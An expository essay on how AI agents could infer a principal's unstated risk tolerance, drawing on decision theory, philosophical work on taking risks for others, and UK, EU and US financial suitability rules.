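# Inferring a Person's Unstated Risk Tolerance from Vague Instructions

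## What risk tolerance is and how instructions leave it out

Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to accept. Financial advisers, doctors and trustees have long needed some idea of it because they take chances with other people's money and health. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to move money or run commands with little supervision, now need some idea of it too. The person an agent acts for is its principal. Principals seldom say how much risk they will accept, and many have never thought about it. There is no settled answer to how an agent should act in that case. Work on the question draws on decision theory, financial regulation and, more recently, experiments with language models.

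Suppose someone has 100,000 in a current account and tells an agent to "invest this sensibly." A savings account would be sensible, and so would a share fund, which will probably leave the owner richer but may lose a third of its value in a bad year. The agent can't tell from the instruction which one the owner would prefer. Someone else, with a full disk, tells an agent to "clean up the old files." Even after the agent works out what counts as old, it has to decide which files to delete. If it finds a folder nobody has opened for four years and puts the chance that the owner still wants it at one or two per cent, it can't tell from the instruction whether that chance is low enough to delete the folder.

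### Values, probabilities, attitude and capacity

Either decision depends on what the principal values, how likely the various outcomes are, the principal's risk attitude, and their risk capacity. People often confuse these with one another, and an agent that does so will go wrong even when its facts are right.

Risk attitude is how someone weighs possible losses against possible gains when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, isolates it with a medical example. A patient can choose a treatment that is certain to shorten their life by two years, or one with a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all. The second treatment loses 1.8 years on average, so a patient who cares only about the average chooses it. Many people would choose the first to avoid the chance of losing eighteen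 years. These two patients may value every year of life equally and agree about the odds, yet they choose differently, and neither seems to be making a mistake. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give an everyday example with two diners. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One tries the fashionable restaurant and the other books the dull one. An AI assistant that knew their tastes and the odds perfectly would still not know which restaurant to choose for either diner.

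Risk tolerance is how much risk a person is willing to accept. CFA Institute's *New Vistas in Risk Profiling* uses the term more narrowly, for an investor's stable, considered willingness to take risk over the long term, and separates this from the less stable reactions investors show when markets fall. It also criticizes the industry for using "tolerance", "appetite", "attitude" and "capacity" almost interchangeably, sometimes within one firm.

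Risk capacity is how much loss a person's circumstances allow them to bear, whatever their willingness. The same CFA Institute article imagines an investor, Christy, with a million dollars to invest for ten years and no need to touch any of it. If she had to spend the whole portfolio on a single purchase on the last day of the ten years, the right portfolio would change even though her temperament hadn't, because she would have no time to recover from a market drop in the final weeks. The article argues that for most investors capacity matters far more than tolerance, and that advisers neglect it because it is harder to measure. Something similar applies to files. An owner with a nightly backup loses ten minutes to a wrong deletion, while one without a backup may lose their thesis, however bold or timid they are.

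Some advisers would add the risk a person *needs* to take to reach their goals. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide for financial advisers, makes this need one of three factors in a client's profile and warns that need, ability and tolerance often conflict in the same person. *New Vistas*, from the same institute, lists using required returns to choose a portfolio among the industry's errors. It argues that a client with large future commitments has less room for losses, so a high required return is a reason to lower the client's expectations rather than raise the risk. *New Vistas* seems right on this point, because wanting more money does not make a loss easier to survive.

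### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Decision theorists have a standard way of putting values, probabilities and attitude into one calculation. Each possible outcome *o* gets a number, its utility *u(o)*. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of those numbers, with each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$$

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Utilities are hard to interpret, so converting the answer back into money helps. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. If the certainty equivalent is higher than the sure amount on offer, the person should gamble.

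Return to the client with 100,000, and suppose for now that this is everything they own. They can keep it, or put it into something with an even chance of ending at 150,000 or at 70,000. The gamble is worth 110,000 on average. To see what it is worth to the client, one needs the shape of their utility function, and a common choice is

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},\qquad u(x)=\ln x\ \text{ when }\gamma=1$$

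Economists call this constant relative risk aversion. A person with this utility function would give up the same percentage of their wealth to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, whether they were rich or poor. γ measures how averse they are to risk. When γ is zero, they care only about the average outcome, and as γ grows, they give more weight to bad outcomes.

A client with γ = 1 should take the gamble. The logarithms of 150,000 and 70,000 are about 11.918 and 11.156, and their average, 11.537, is the logarithm of roughly 102,500, which is more than 100,000. For a client with γ = 3, utility is −1/(2x²), and the certainty equivalent is the amount whose inverse square equals the average of the inverse squares of 150,000 and 70,000. That amount is about 89,700, so this client should refuse, and would rather give up 10,000 of their savings than face the gamble. The two clients may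 have given the same agent the same instruction, but the choice that suits one would be wrong for the other. The right choice switches from taking the gamble to refusing it at a γ of about 1.34, so two clients can need different choices without either having an extreme attitude to risk.

Circumstances can also reverse the answer. If the more cautious client has another 500,000 in safe assets and γ stays at 3, the choice is between 600,000 for certain and an even chance of 650,000 or 570,000. The certainty equivalent of the gamble is now about 606,100, so the client should accept it. An agent that correctly inferred the client's attitude to risk but ignored the rest of their finances would wrongly decline.

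The curve of the utility function may reflect a dislike of risk, or only that an extra 10,000 means less to someone who already has plenty. In Thoma's medical case only the dislike of risk is left, because each year of life counts the same. Some theorists therefore represent risk attitude separately from utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting it. The eighteen-year gamble has a worst case of −18 and a 90% chance of doing 18 better. Someone whose function is r(p) = p² gives that 90% a weight of 0.81, so the gamble scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. That is worse than a certain −2, so they choose the safe treatment without valuing any year of life differently from their neighbour. Each formalism contains a quantity, γ or the shape of *r*, that the instruction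 doesn't specify, and for an agent this matters more than which formalism it uses.

### A missing fact and a missing attitude

An instruction is underspecified when, even with its context, it does not determine what the agent should do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses nearly this definition and distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the words themselves. The words "Delete the draft" are clear, but the instruction is underspecified if the folder contains two drafts rather than one.

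An instruction to delete a draft can leave out both a fact and an attitude. The missing fact is which draft the principal means. The agent can check the dates or ask, and it will recognise the answer when it gets it. The missing attitude is how sure the principal wants the agent to be before it deletes, and the agent could search the whole disk without learning this. Suppose removing an unwanted file is worth 1 to the principal and losing a wanted one is worth −50. A risk-neutral principal wants the deletion whenever the chance that the file matters is below 1 in 51, about 2%. A principal who gives losses double weight wants it only below 1 in 101, about 1%. If the agent puts the chance at 1.5%, it should delete the file for the first principal but not for the second.

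A missing attitude is also much easier to overlook. An agent cannot run a command to delete a file without naming the file, but it can run one without specifying how confident it should be before deleting. Whatever the agent does amounts to picking a confidence threshold, and the job looks finished afterwards. She and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks a tool call unless the agent can trace it to evidence in its context. One of their tests is whether the agent has settled on a single reading of a vague request, as when a user says to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it. A reader can list possible readings of "handle", such as pay, refuse or ask, but a threshold is a matter of degree, so it tends not to appear on such a list.

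An experiment on a related problem fits this account. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred either the goal, the context or the constraints (the rules on what the agent may touch). It tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls), for 20,160 runs in all. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. Removing the goal cut completion to 13.8%. Removing the constraints left completion at 77.5%, but compliance with the now unstated constraints dropped to 4.7%. Nobody had told the agents these rules, so the low compliance doesn't count heavily against them. It is more telling that they asked questions in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, compared with 15.6% with missing context and 31.8% with a missing goal. The agents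 asked much more often when the gap kept them from completing the task.

A constraint such as "do not open the credentials file" is not a risk attitude, so the 4.9% does not measure how often agents ask about risk. A missing attitude is probably harder to spot than a missing rule, because principals can usually state their rules when asked, but few could state their γ. Models are poor at judging how much information is missing even in tidy puzzles. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems that lacked exactly two needed facts, and the models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. High stakes do not seem to help either, since Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that coding agents with vague instructions barely respond to how far the damage could spread.

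### Whose attitude should count

Even if the agent notices this, it still needs a view about whose attitude to risk to act on. Philosophers had already considered this question for doctors and next of kin, and Thoma sorts their answers into three views. On the *permissive* view, someone who takes risks for another may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the *required* view, they must use one particular attitude, perhaps strict neutrality or marked caution, regardless of how either person feels about risk. On the *deferential* view, they should use the other person's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

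Deference has the most obvious appeal. Its defenders say that respecting a person's autonomy includes respecting the risks they want to take, and that a gamble a timid person would hate is not in that person's interest. On the permissive side, Thoma cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thinks a decision-maker may reasonably refuse to risk a disaster while they are in charge, even if the other person would have taken the risk. Human practice gives deference little support. Thoma reports a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for them.

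Whether to defer to someone's risk attitude depends partly on what a risk attitude is. If an adviser gambles a cautious client's savings without asking and wins, Buchak would say the client has lost nothing, because a risk attitude is a way of pursuing one's ends and the client's ends were served. Other theorists hold that people care about the risks themselves, so the client was deprived of something despite the winnings. Thoma argues that the usual case for deference extends easily to risk attitudes on this second view but becomes doubtful on Buchak's. She compares a purely instrumental attitude to a habit of always picking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for you need not respect.

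Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should defer to patients' risk attitudes on either account of what those attitudes are. Some patients always play safe and wish they didn't. Makins thinks a doctor should defer to the attitude such a patient endorses on reflection, and people can have reflective views about their risk attitudes whichever account is right. This is persuasive, but it makes the agent's job harder, because a record of past choices shows a person's habits, which may be habits they want to change.

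Thoma mostly discusses cases where the decision-maker knows the other person's attitude to risk. An agent with a vague instruction does not know it, and there are four competing positions on what should happen then. The first is that the agent should ask, because the attitude is the principal's and a clarifying question is the most direct way to learn it. The second is that the agent should default to caution until it knows better, which is roughly what Buchak's "risk principle" requires of anyone choosing for a stranger. The third is that the agent should estimate the principal's attitude from whatever it knows about them and act on the estimate. The fourth is that the developer should fix a level of risk in advance. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that are off-the-shelf tools from agents that are proxies for their users, and a preset level suits the tools better.

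## The case for asking first: how financial suitability rules work

An agent that acts without asking makes the principal bear a risk they never agreed to. The law already applies a version of this argument to financial advisers. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, they must try to learn a client's risk tolerance before they recommend an investment. Regulators call this requirement suitability, because the advice has to suit the client's circumstances, aims and risk tolerance.

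The duty also applies to people who trade for a client without making an explicit recommendation. In the US, a trade that a broker makes without telling the customer counts as an implicit recommendation, according to guidance from the brokerage regulator FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority). UK rules cover a manager's "decisions to trade" as well as advice. If a client gave a UK investment manager £100,000 with only the instruction to "invest this sensibly", and the manager knew nothing else about the client, buying a share fund would break the rules.

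### What an adviser has to find out

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must use reasonable diligence to learn the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon they may have to turn investments into cash) and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. A broker may skip an item only after documenting specific reasons why it is irrelevant to this customer, and can't disclaim any of these duties.

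In June 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to retail customers. *Suitability Obligations*, Open Exam Prep's study guide for brokers, summarises the regulation as requiring brokers to act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and not to put their own financial interests first. The regulation's care obligation requires reasonable diligence, care and skill. Brokers must understand the risks, rewards and costs of what they recommend, and must have a reasonable basis for thinking it is in the customer's best interest given that customer's investment profile. This standard is stricter than Rule 2111's, but the profile contains the same items as FINRA's, including risk tolerance.

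The EU's list is shorter. Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the directive on investment firms, requires a firm to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, their financial situation including their ability to bear losses, and their objectives including their risk tolerance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses nearly the same wording in its rulebook, under *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*. Other kinds of investment advice, such as advice on many pensions, fall under *COBS 9 Suitability (including basic advice)*, which has similar requirements.

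A UK adviser helping the client with 100,000 would first decide how much information the service requires. The adviser would then ask which investments the client knows and has traded, what they earn and own, and what regular commitments they have. The next questions would cover the purpose of the money, how long the client can leave it invested, and their preferences about risk. Only then could the adviser consider a particular fund. The fund would have to meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance, and the client would have to be able to bear the possible losses and understand the risks.

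Most of these questions are about facts. An AI agent with access to a client's bank account could work out their income, savings and regular bills without asking, so its interview would be shorter than a human adviser's. The agent would still have to ask about the client's risk preferences, which bank statements don't record.

COBS 9A treats willingness and capacity as separate requirements, and an investment has to satisfy both. A bold client who can't afford a loss gets a cautious recommendation, and so does a timid client who could easily afford one. In the US, FINRA's guidance covers both ideas with one term, describing risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. But Rule 2111 separately forbids a recommendation unless the broker reasonably believes that the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment.

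These rules also establish that, in finance, the client's risk attitude should count, not the adviser's. The clearest case in COBS 9A involves one person representing another, such as a daughter who manages her father's investments. The firm must use the father's finances and objectives, but the daughter's knowledge and experience, since she has to understand the products. In Thoma's terms, this is the deferential view of risk attitude, limited by what the client can afford to lose.

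### Contradictory answers and missing ones

An answer is useful only if the client understood the question. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which publishes guidelines on the EU rules, warns firms against relying on clients' self-assessments. A firm should ask how much a client would accept losing over a given period, rather than simply whether they are comfortable with risk, and should ask for financial figures rather than whether they have enough money to invest. COBS 9A similarly requires firms to ask questions that clients are likely to understand and to use questionnaires or software that suit their own clients.

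Clients also contradict themselves. Someone may want rapid growth and no losses, or call themselves adventurous and then reject every example of a loss. Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565 (*Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*), which fills in the detail of MiFID II, requires firms to take steps to ensure that a client's information is consistent, for instance by looking for obvious inaccuracies. FINRA's more direct guidance is that when a customer's objectives seem to conflict, the firm should clarify what the customer intends and, if necessary, reconcile the objectives or decide how to handle the difference. A language model given two conflicting signals can easily settle on a compromise, and the client may not want that compromise or the risk that comes with it.

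Firms don't have to investigate every answer. In the US, asking the customer ordinarily counts as reasonable diligence, and a broker may generally rely on the reply. The exceptions include confusing questions, clear signs of diminished mental capacity and other "red flags" that an answer may be wrong. A UK firm may rely on what clients tell it unless the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. People's answers about risk may be unreliable even when they understand the question, but that is a separate problem.

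The US and European rules differ most when the client doesn't answer. COBS 9A and Article 54 both prohibit a firm from recommending an investment if it has not obtained the required information. That information includes risk tolerance, so a firm that knows everything else about a client still may not make a recommendation, even a cautious one. The firm also may not encourage the client to leave questions unanswered.

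An American broker has more discretion when a customer withholds information. FINRA's guidance forbids assumptions about anything the customer declines to disclose, but missing information does not automatically rule out a recommendation. The broker must consider whether the remaining information still gives a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is suitable. FINRA gives the example of a firm that recommends only liquid securities to a category of customers. That firm may decide that it doesn't need to ask about their liquidity needs, because the answer wouldn't affect the advice.

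The same reasoning can apply to risk attitude. Take the earlier client who has another 500,000 in safe assets and is offered a gamble with 100,000. The gamble is the better choice if γ, the measure of risk aversion, is below about 7.9. If the agent has good reason to think the client's γ is below that, it doesn't need to know whether it is 1 or 3. Without the 500,000, those two values lead to different choices, so the agent does need to know. On the American approach, a gap in the profile matters when filling it could change the recommendation. That seems the better model for an AI agent, though it relies on the agent to judge correctly which gaps matter. The European rule is cruder, but it is harder for an agent to find reasons not to follow it.

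In the UK, a client who won't answer a firm's questions can still ask it to carry out a particular deal without advice, and the firm should then get written confirmation of the instruction. Because the client has chosen the investment, the firm no longer has to work out which one suits them, although it may have other duties, such as checking that the client understands the product. Similarly, if the owner of some files won't say how much risk of losing something is acceptable, an AI agent could list the folders it would delete and let the owner pick.

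### What happened when firms asked

A duty to ask guarantees very little about the quality of the questions. *Assessing suitability*, a 2011 review by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, examined how British firms established the risk their customers would and could take. It started from 366 customer files that the regulator had already judged unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010. In 199 of them (54%), the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. The figures show that risk was a common reason for unsuitable advice among firms that had a legal duty to ask about it. They don't give a failure rate for the industry, since some of the files came from firms that the FSA had picked because they were higher-risk.

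The FSA also examined 11 risk-profiling tools, mostly questionnaires with a scoring system, and found that nine were likely to give misleading results in some circumstances. One firm just had customers choose a number from 1 to 10 on a scale between low and high risk, so it couldn't know whether a customer's 6 meant the same as its own. On another questionnaire, customers had to say when they needed to "get back the money you invest, or start receiving an income from it," though someone might need the income now and the capital in twenty years. On a third, customers had to say whether they liked putting some of their money in risky investments, without being told how much money or how much risk.

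Even when a customer answered sensibly, the scoring could produce an unsuitable result. In some tools, changing one answer moved the customer into a higher risk category. Other tools combined attitude to risk, capacity for loss, age and the length of the investment in a single score, so a high mark on one could cancel out a low mark on another. Many firms considered attitude to risk but took too little account of capacity for loss. Some had no category for people who should have kept their money in cash.

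One firm's questionnaire offered "neither yes or no" as an answer to several questions and scored it as a medium attitude to risk. Customers might have chosen it because they didn't understand the question, had never invested, or disagreed with every option. Someone who chose it each time could end up in the middle risk category without having expressed any view about risk. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it treats silence as a request for moderate risk.

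Vague words also caused trouble when firms described a risk category and asked the customer to confirm it. The FSA objected to "reasonable," "steady" and "moderate variation," which some firms used for portfolios whose value could swing widely. It also objected to flattering descriptions such as "you are a sensible investor," because customers might agree with the compliment rather than the risk. One firm's research found that customers considered shares riskier than the label "cautious" had led them to expect. If professionals and their customers read these words so differently, an agent can't learn much about someone's risk tolerance from "invest this sensibly."

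Some of the better firms assessed attitude and capacity separately. One tool tested each idea with several questions and flagged conflicting answers for the adviser to discuss with the customer. At another firm, advisers showed customers a provisional rating and recorded whether it was right, and why. When a customer's goals required more risk than they wished to take, the FSA wanted the adviser to explain the conflict and the alternatives, such as saving more, spending less, retiring later or accepting more risk. If the customer could not afford the possible loss, the adviser should tell them that the higher return was unrealistic. One firm had instead overridden the customer's risk level to make the investment meet their needs.

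The regulator finalised the guidance later that year with only minor changes of wording, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*. The guidance did not fix the problem quickly. The FSA later reviewed wealth managers by comparing portfolios with the client information on file, as it explained in a letter to the firms. Vasilieff's *Could new risk tools end suitability failures?* reports that the FSA judged 14 of 16 firms to pose a high or medium-high risk of harm to clients, and that 79% of the files fell short. The regulatory consultant Rory Percival later called the improvement since 2011 inadequate in Financial Planning Today's *Rory Percival warns*. These failures are not a reason to stop asking, since an adviser who never asks will presumably do no better, but they weaken the idea that an agent has met its obligation once it has asked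 the user a question and received a reply.

### Suggestions for people like you

The UK has made an exception to the rule that firms must assess each client. Under "targeted support," a firm can suggest an investment or pension decision to someone because it suits people in a similar position. The FCA's board confirmed the final rules on 26 February 2026, according to the FCA's *PS25/22*, and they took effect on 6 April. Baxter, in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reports an estimate that at least 18 million people may use the service within a decade.

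Under the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support*, a firm first identifies a situation that many of its customers share and defines a "consumer segment" of people in that situation. It lists the characteristics a person must have to belong to the segment, and those that exclude them. It then prepares one suggestion for the segment, and must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the suggestion suits the people in it. When dealing with an individual customer, the firm checks only whether they belong to the segment.

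A bank might define a segment of customers who keep more than a year's spending in a current account, won't need the surplus for at least five years, and have no expensive debts. It might then suggest a particular diversified fund to them. The bank may make assumptions about these customers without asking them, including about their attitude to risk, if the assumptions are reasonable and it has evidence about this type of customer. Under FINRA's guidance, an American broker may not make such assumptions about a customer who declines to answer.

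The regime even limits how much a firm may ask. A segment must be detailed enough for the firm to judge whether the suggestion suits its members, but not so detailed that it amounts to a comprehensive look at a person's circumstances. The FCA is concerned that customers who answer a long list of questions will think they have received full individual advice. CMS's *Targeted support* explains that the firm must also hold back the suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may not suit a particular customer, for example because of something the customer volunteered. The law firm A&O Shearman describes the service as a one-off, with no continuing assessment.

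A regulator committed to asking has thus accepted that a suggestion based on limited information can be better than none. The FCA expects firms to offer targeted support only where it should leave people better off than without it. The stricter rule doesn't include this comparison, so it stops firms from giving unsuitable advice but does nothing for clients who get no advice. The exception is still narrower than it may look to the developer of an AI agent, because the firm only makes a suggestion and the customer decides whether to follow it. If an agent both suggests a fund and buys it, the customer has no chance to reject it as too risky.

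### AI agents at the edge of the rules

In *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, the FCA said that companies offering AI agents to UK consumers may need its authorisation once the agents go beyond providing information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company, Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. The FCA also acknowledged that these legal questions become harder when a language model relies on personal context. A chatbot that remembers someone's salary, debts and worries can easily move from giving general information to giving something very like advice.

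Regulated firms remain responsible for the AI agents they use, whether they build or buy them. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, they have to understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. EU law had already taken a similar position on automated advice. In the UK version of Article 54 that Better Regulation reproduces, the firm has the duty to assess suitability, and using an electronic system does not reduce that duty. The firm is therefore still responsible for an unsuitable trade if its system never asked the client about risk tolerance.

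The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. A firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Six days later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Such limits are useful, but permission to act is different from risk tolerance. A customer can authorise an agent to make any trade up to 10,000 without saying whether they would mind losing 3,000 of it.

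Many people already take financial questions to AI systems outside this framework. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reported in July that few of them realise the protections covering licensed advisers don't apply. The same article cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI for financial questions in the past year. In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that only 40% of people who use AI for advice know they have no recourse if it goes wrong. According to Professional Adviser, Rusu added that the FCA's answer was to make the existing boundary clear rather than simply expand its remit. For now, licensed firms have a strict duty to ask,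 but a general-purpose assistant can often answer the same person without one.

### How an assistant differs from an adviser

Even if the law did extend to every assistant, asking first would be less practical for an assistant than for an adviser. An adviser may interview a client for an hour, then use the answers for years on a few decisions that each involve a lot of money. An assistant may take forty small actions in an afternoon for someone who sent it one message. If the user had to spend thirty seconds answering questions before each action, that would take twenty minutes, in which they might have finished the job alone.

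Financial regulators don't demand a full interview for trivial sums. COBS 9 has an old exception for small life insurance policies from friendly societies, which are owned by their members. If the premium is no more than £50 a year, the adviser only needs to know the income and expenditure of the client and their dependants. It seems unreasonable to hold an assistant to a stricter standard for a low-stakes task such as tidying a downloads folder.

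An assistant is closer to a discretionary portfolio manager, who trades for a client without asking about each trade. The manager learns the client's objectives, finances and risk tolerance at the start, agrees a mandate that limits what they may do, and keeps the information up to date. Each trade must then fit what the manager knows. The manager meets the duty to know the client's risk tolerance while asking far fewer questions, and an assistant could do the same. For example, a user might tell the assistant once that it can delete anything that has a backup but must ask about everything else.

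A mandate also has to cover risks that add up. FINRA requires a broker to consider whether a series of trades is excessive when taken together, even if each would be suitable alone. Suppose an agent deletes fifty folders, each with an independent 1.5% chance of containing something the owner wants. The chance of losing at least one wanted folder is about 53%. An owner who would accept a 1.5% risk may well object to a 53% risk, so the agent can't find out whether the whole job is acceptable by asking about a single folder.

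A more serious difficulty is that an assistant does many kinds of work, and people accept different risks for different purposes. The FSA noted that a customer may want less risk with short-term savings than with a pension, and FINRA allows one customer to have a different profile for each account. A broker may not use an answer about one account to justify a recommendation that would be wrong for another. An assistant that handles someone's savings, email, travel and computer files can't assume that a single answer covers them all. Past behaviour is an imperfect substitute for asking. One firm that the FCA praised declined to rely only on a customer's existing investments as evidence of their attitude to risk, because an earlier adviser might have chosen them badly.

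The case for strict rules rests partly on how brokers are paid. FINRA introduces suitability as a matter of fair dealing in sales. A broker on commission has a reason to assume that a silent customer would welcome the more profitable product, and a ban on assumptions means the broker can't use that silence to justify the sale. This reason for the ban doesn't apply to an assistant that earns nothing from its choice, but it does apply if the developer takes a cut of each trade or benefits when agents finish more tasks without stopping. The other reason for asking, that the principal has to live with the result, applies regardless of who pays the agent.

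Some users send one message and leave. Advisers meet similar customers. In another of the FCA's examples, a customer who wanted only a "one-off thing" questioned why she had to disclose all her finances, and the adviser persuaded her that it mattered. An assistant can try the same, but its user may be asleep by the time the question appears. Suitability law would require the assistant to wait for an answer. Waiting is usually right for 100,000 in a current account, because the money will still be there in the morning, but it is less clearly right when the user has asked to rebook a cancelled flight and the last seats are selling.

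## The case for a cautious default

An agent whose user is asleep may have to act before it can find out how much risk the user would accept. Lara Buchak has argued that anyone in this position should be cautious, although she was writing about human decision-makers. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and ease a pulled muscle slightly. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either for your own shoulder but should put ice on his. If you used heat, he could criticise you even if the injury turned out to be a spasm, and even if he would have chosen heat himself.

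Buchak generalises this into the Risk Principle. When you choose for someone else, you should assume that they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", unless you know that their attitude is different, in which case you should use that. So she agrees with the deferential view when the person's attitude is known, and adds a rule for when it isn't.

The rule applies to risk attitudes but not to tastes. If you are buying ice cream for a friend and know only that most people prefer chocolate, you have enough reason to buy chocolate. But if most people would take a certain gamble and a sizeable minority would refuse it, Buchak thinks it is not permissible to take it for a stranger. The FCA's targeted support is more permissive, since it allows such assumptions about a whole group of customers.

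### Giving bad outcomes more weight

"Risk-avoidant" has an exact meaning in Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. If *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome and *u*ₙ that of the best, the method used earlier for the eighteen-year gamble has this general form:

$$REU=u_1+\sum_{k=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least }u_k)\big)\,(u_k-u_{k-1})$$

The weighting function *r* gives an impossible improvement a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

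An even chance of 150 or 70, this time measured in utility rather than money, has an expected utility of 110. Someone whose risk function is r(p) = p² is sure of at least 70 and gives the 50% chance of 80 more a weight of only 0.25. They value the gamble at 70 + 0.25 × 80 = 90, so they would rather have a certain 100. Someone with r(p) = √p would value the same gamble at about 127. Buchak regards all these people as rational, because utilities and probabilities don't determine how much a good outcome should make up for a bad one.

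### Buchak's reasons

Buchak's main argument is about how you could justify your choice to the person afterwards. You owe them an explanation whenever another choice would have turned out better. Suppose you used ice and the injury was a spasm, which heat would have relieved. You can point to the intense pain that heat might have caused if the injury had been a pulled muscle. But if you used heat and it was a pulled muscle, it sounds irresponsible to point to the relief they might have had. Buchak concludes that a worse outcome needs a stronger justification. You would have one if you knew that the person thought the gamble worthwhile, but you don't know that.

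Buchak rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case and ignoring everything else, because you still owe some explanation when things go fairly well but could have gone better. For example, if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should use heat.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. She would need her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to make them late by fixing the belts. This holds even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to go without. By the same reasoning, an agent would need the owner's permission to delete a folder it is unsure about, but not to leave the disk full for another night.

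### What "within reason" has to settle

Without some limit on caution, the principle would turn into maximin, and the agent would never delete anything. Buchak's example of excessive caution is a person who never leaves home because driving might cause an accident. This person's preferences are consistent, but they give too little weight to the good things the person is missing. Buchak admits she can't draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes.

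In the 2019 paper she tentatively suggests that it is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. By her account, this is far more cautious than most people are. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) restates the figure as r(0.5) = 1/6, which makes the gamble between 150 and 70 worth about 83. If the alternative were a certain 85, someone with r(p) = p² would gamble, but an agent following the default would not.

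The figure fixes *r* only for a probability of one half, but agents mostly deal with much smaller risks, so an agent needs the whole curve to use the principle. Suppose again that removing an unwanted file is worth 1 and losing a wanted one is worth −50. If *r* is a power of *p* that passes through Buchak's figure, the worst 1% of outcomes gets about 2.6% of the weight, and the agent should delete the file only if the chance that the owner wants it is below about 0.76%. If *r* instead spreads the extra weight evenly over the worse half, the worst 1% gets about 1.7% of the weight, and the limit rises to about 1.2%. If the file has a 1% chance of being wanted, the agent should keep it under the first function and delete it under the second, although both functions imply the same caution about an even gamble.

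Buchak does not say who should choose the curve. She notes that her figure roughly matches the weight that participants in a study by Nord gave to the worse-off half of a group in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes. That match is weak support for a limit on how cautious one person may be about their own money or files. In practice the developer would have to choose the curve, so a cautious default also fixes a risk level in advance. The developer would still have less freedom than under the fourth position, because the level would have to match the most caution a reasonable person could want. In 2017 Buchak allowed that someone might defend a milder default. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) offered a general schema for taking risks on behalf of others, with several ways of filling it in.

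### Missed gains

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether developers should default to more risk-averse models. One reason to hesitate is that a missed gain is also a harm. If an agent leaves 100,000 in cash for thirty years, the owner may retire much poorer than they could have, and they too can ask for an explanation. Treating their complaint as weaker than that of a client who lost money in shares already gives bad outcomes extra weight, and the argument for caution was supposed to show why an agent should do that.

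Buchak considers a version of this objection and concedes that she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution, and that decision theory gives no obvious reason. She defends the principle on the grounds that it fits how we make decisions for others and which complaints we think reasonable.

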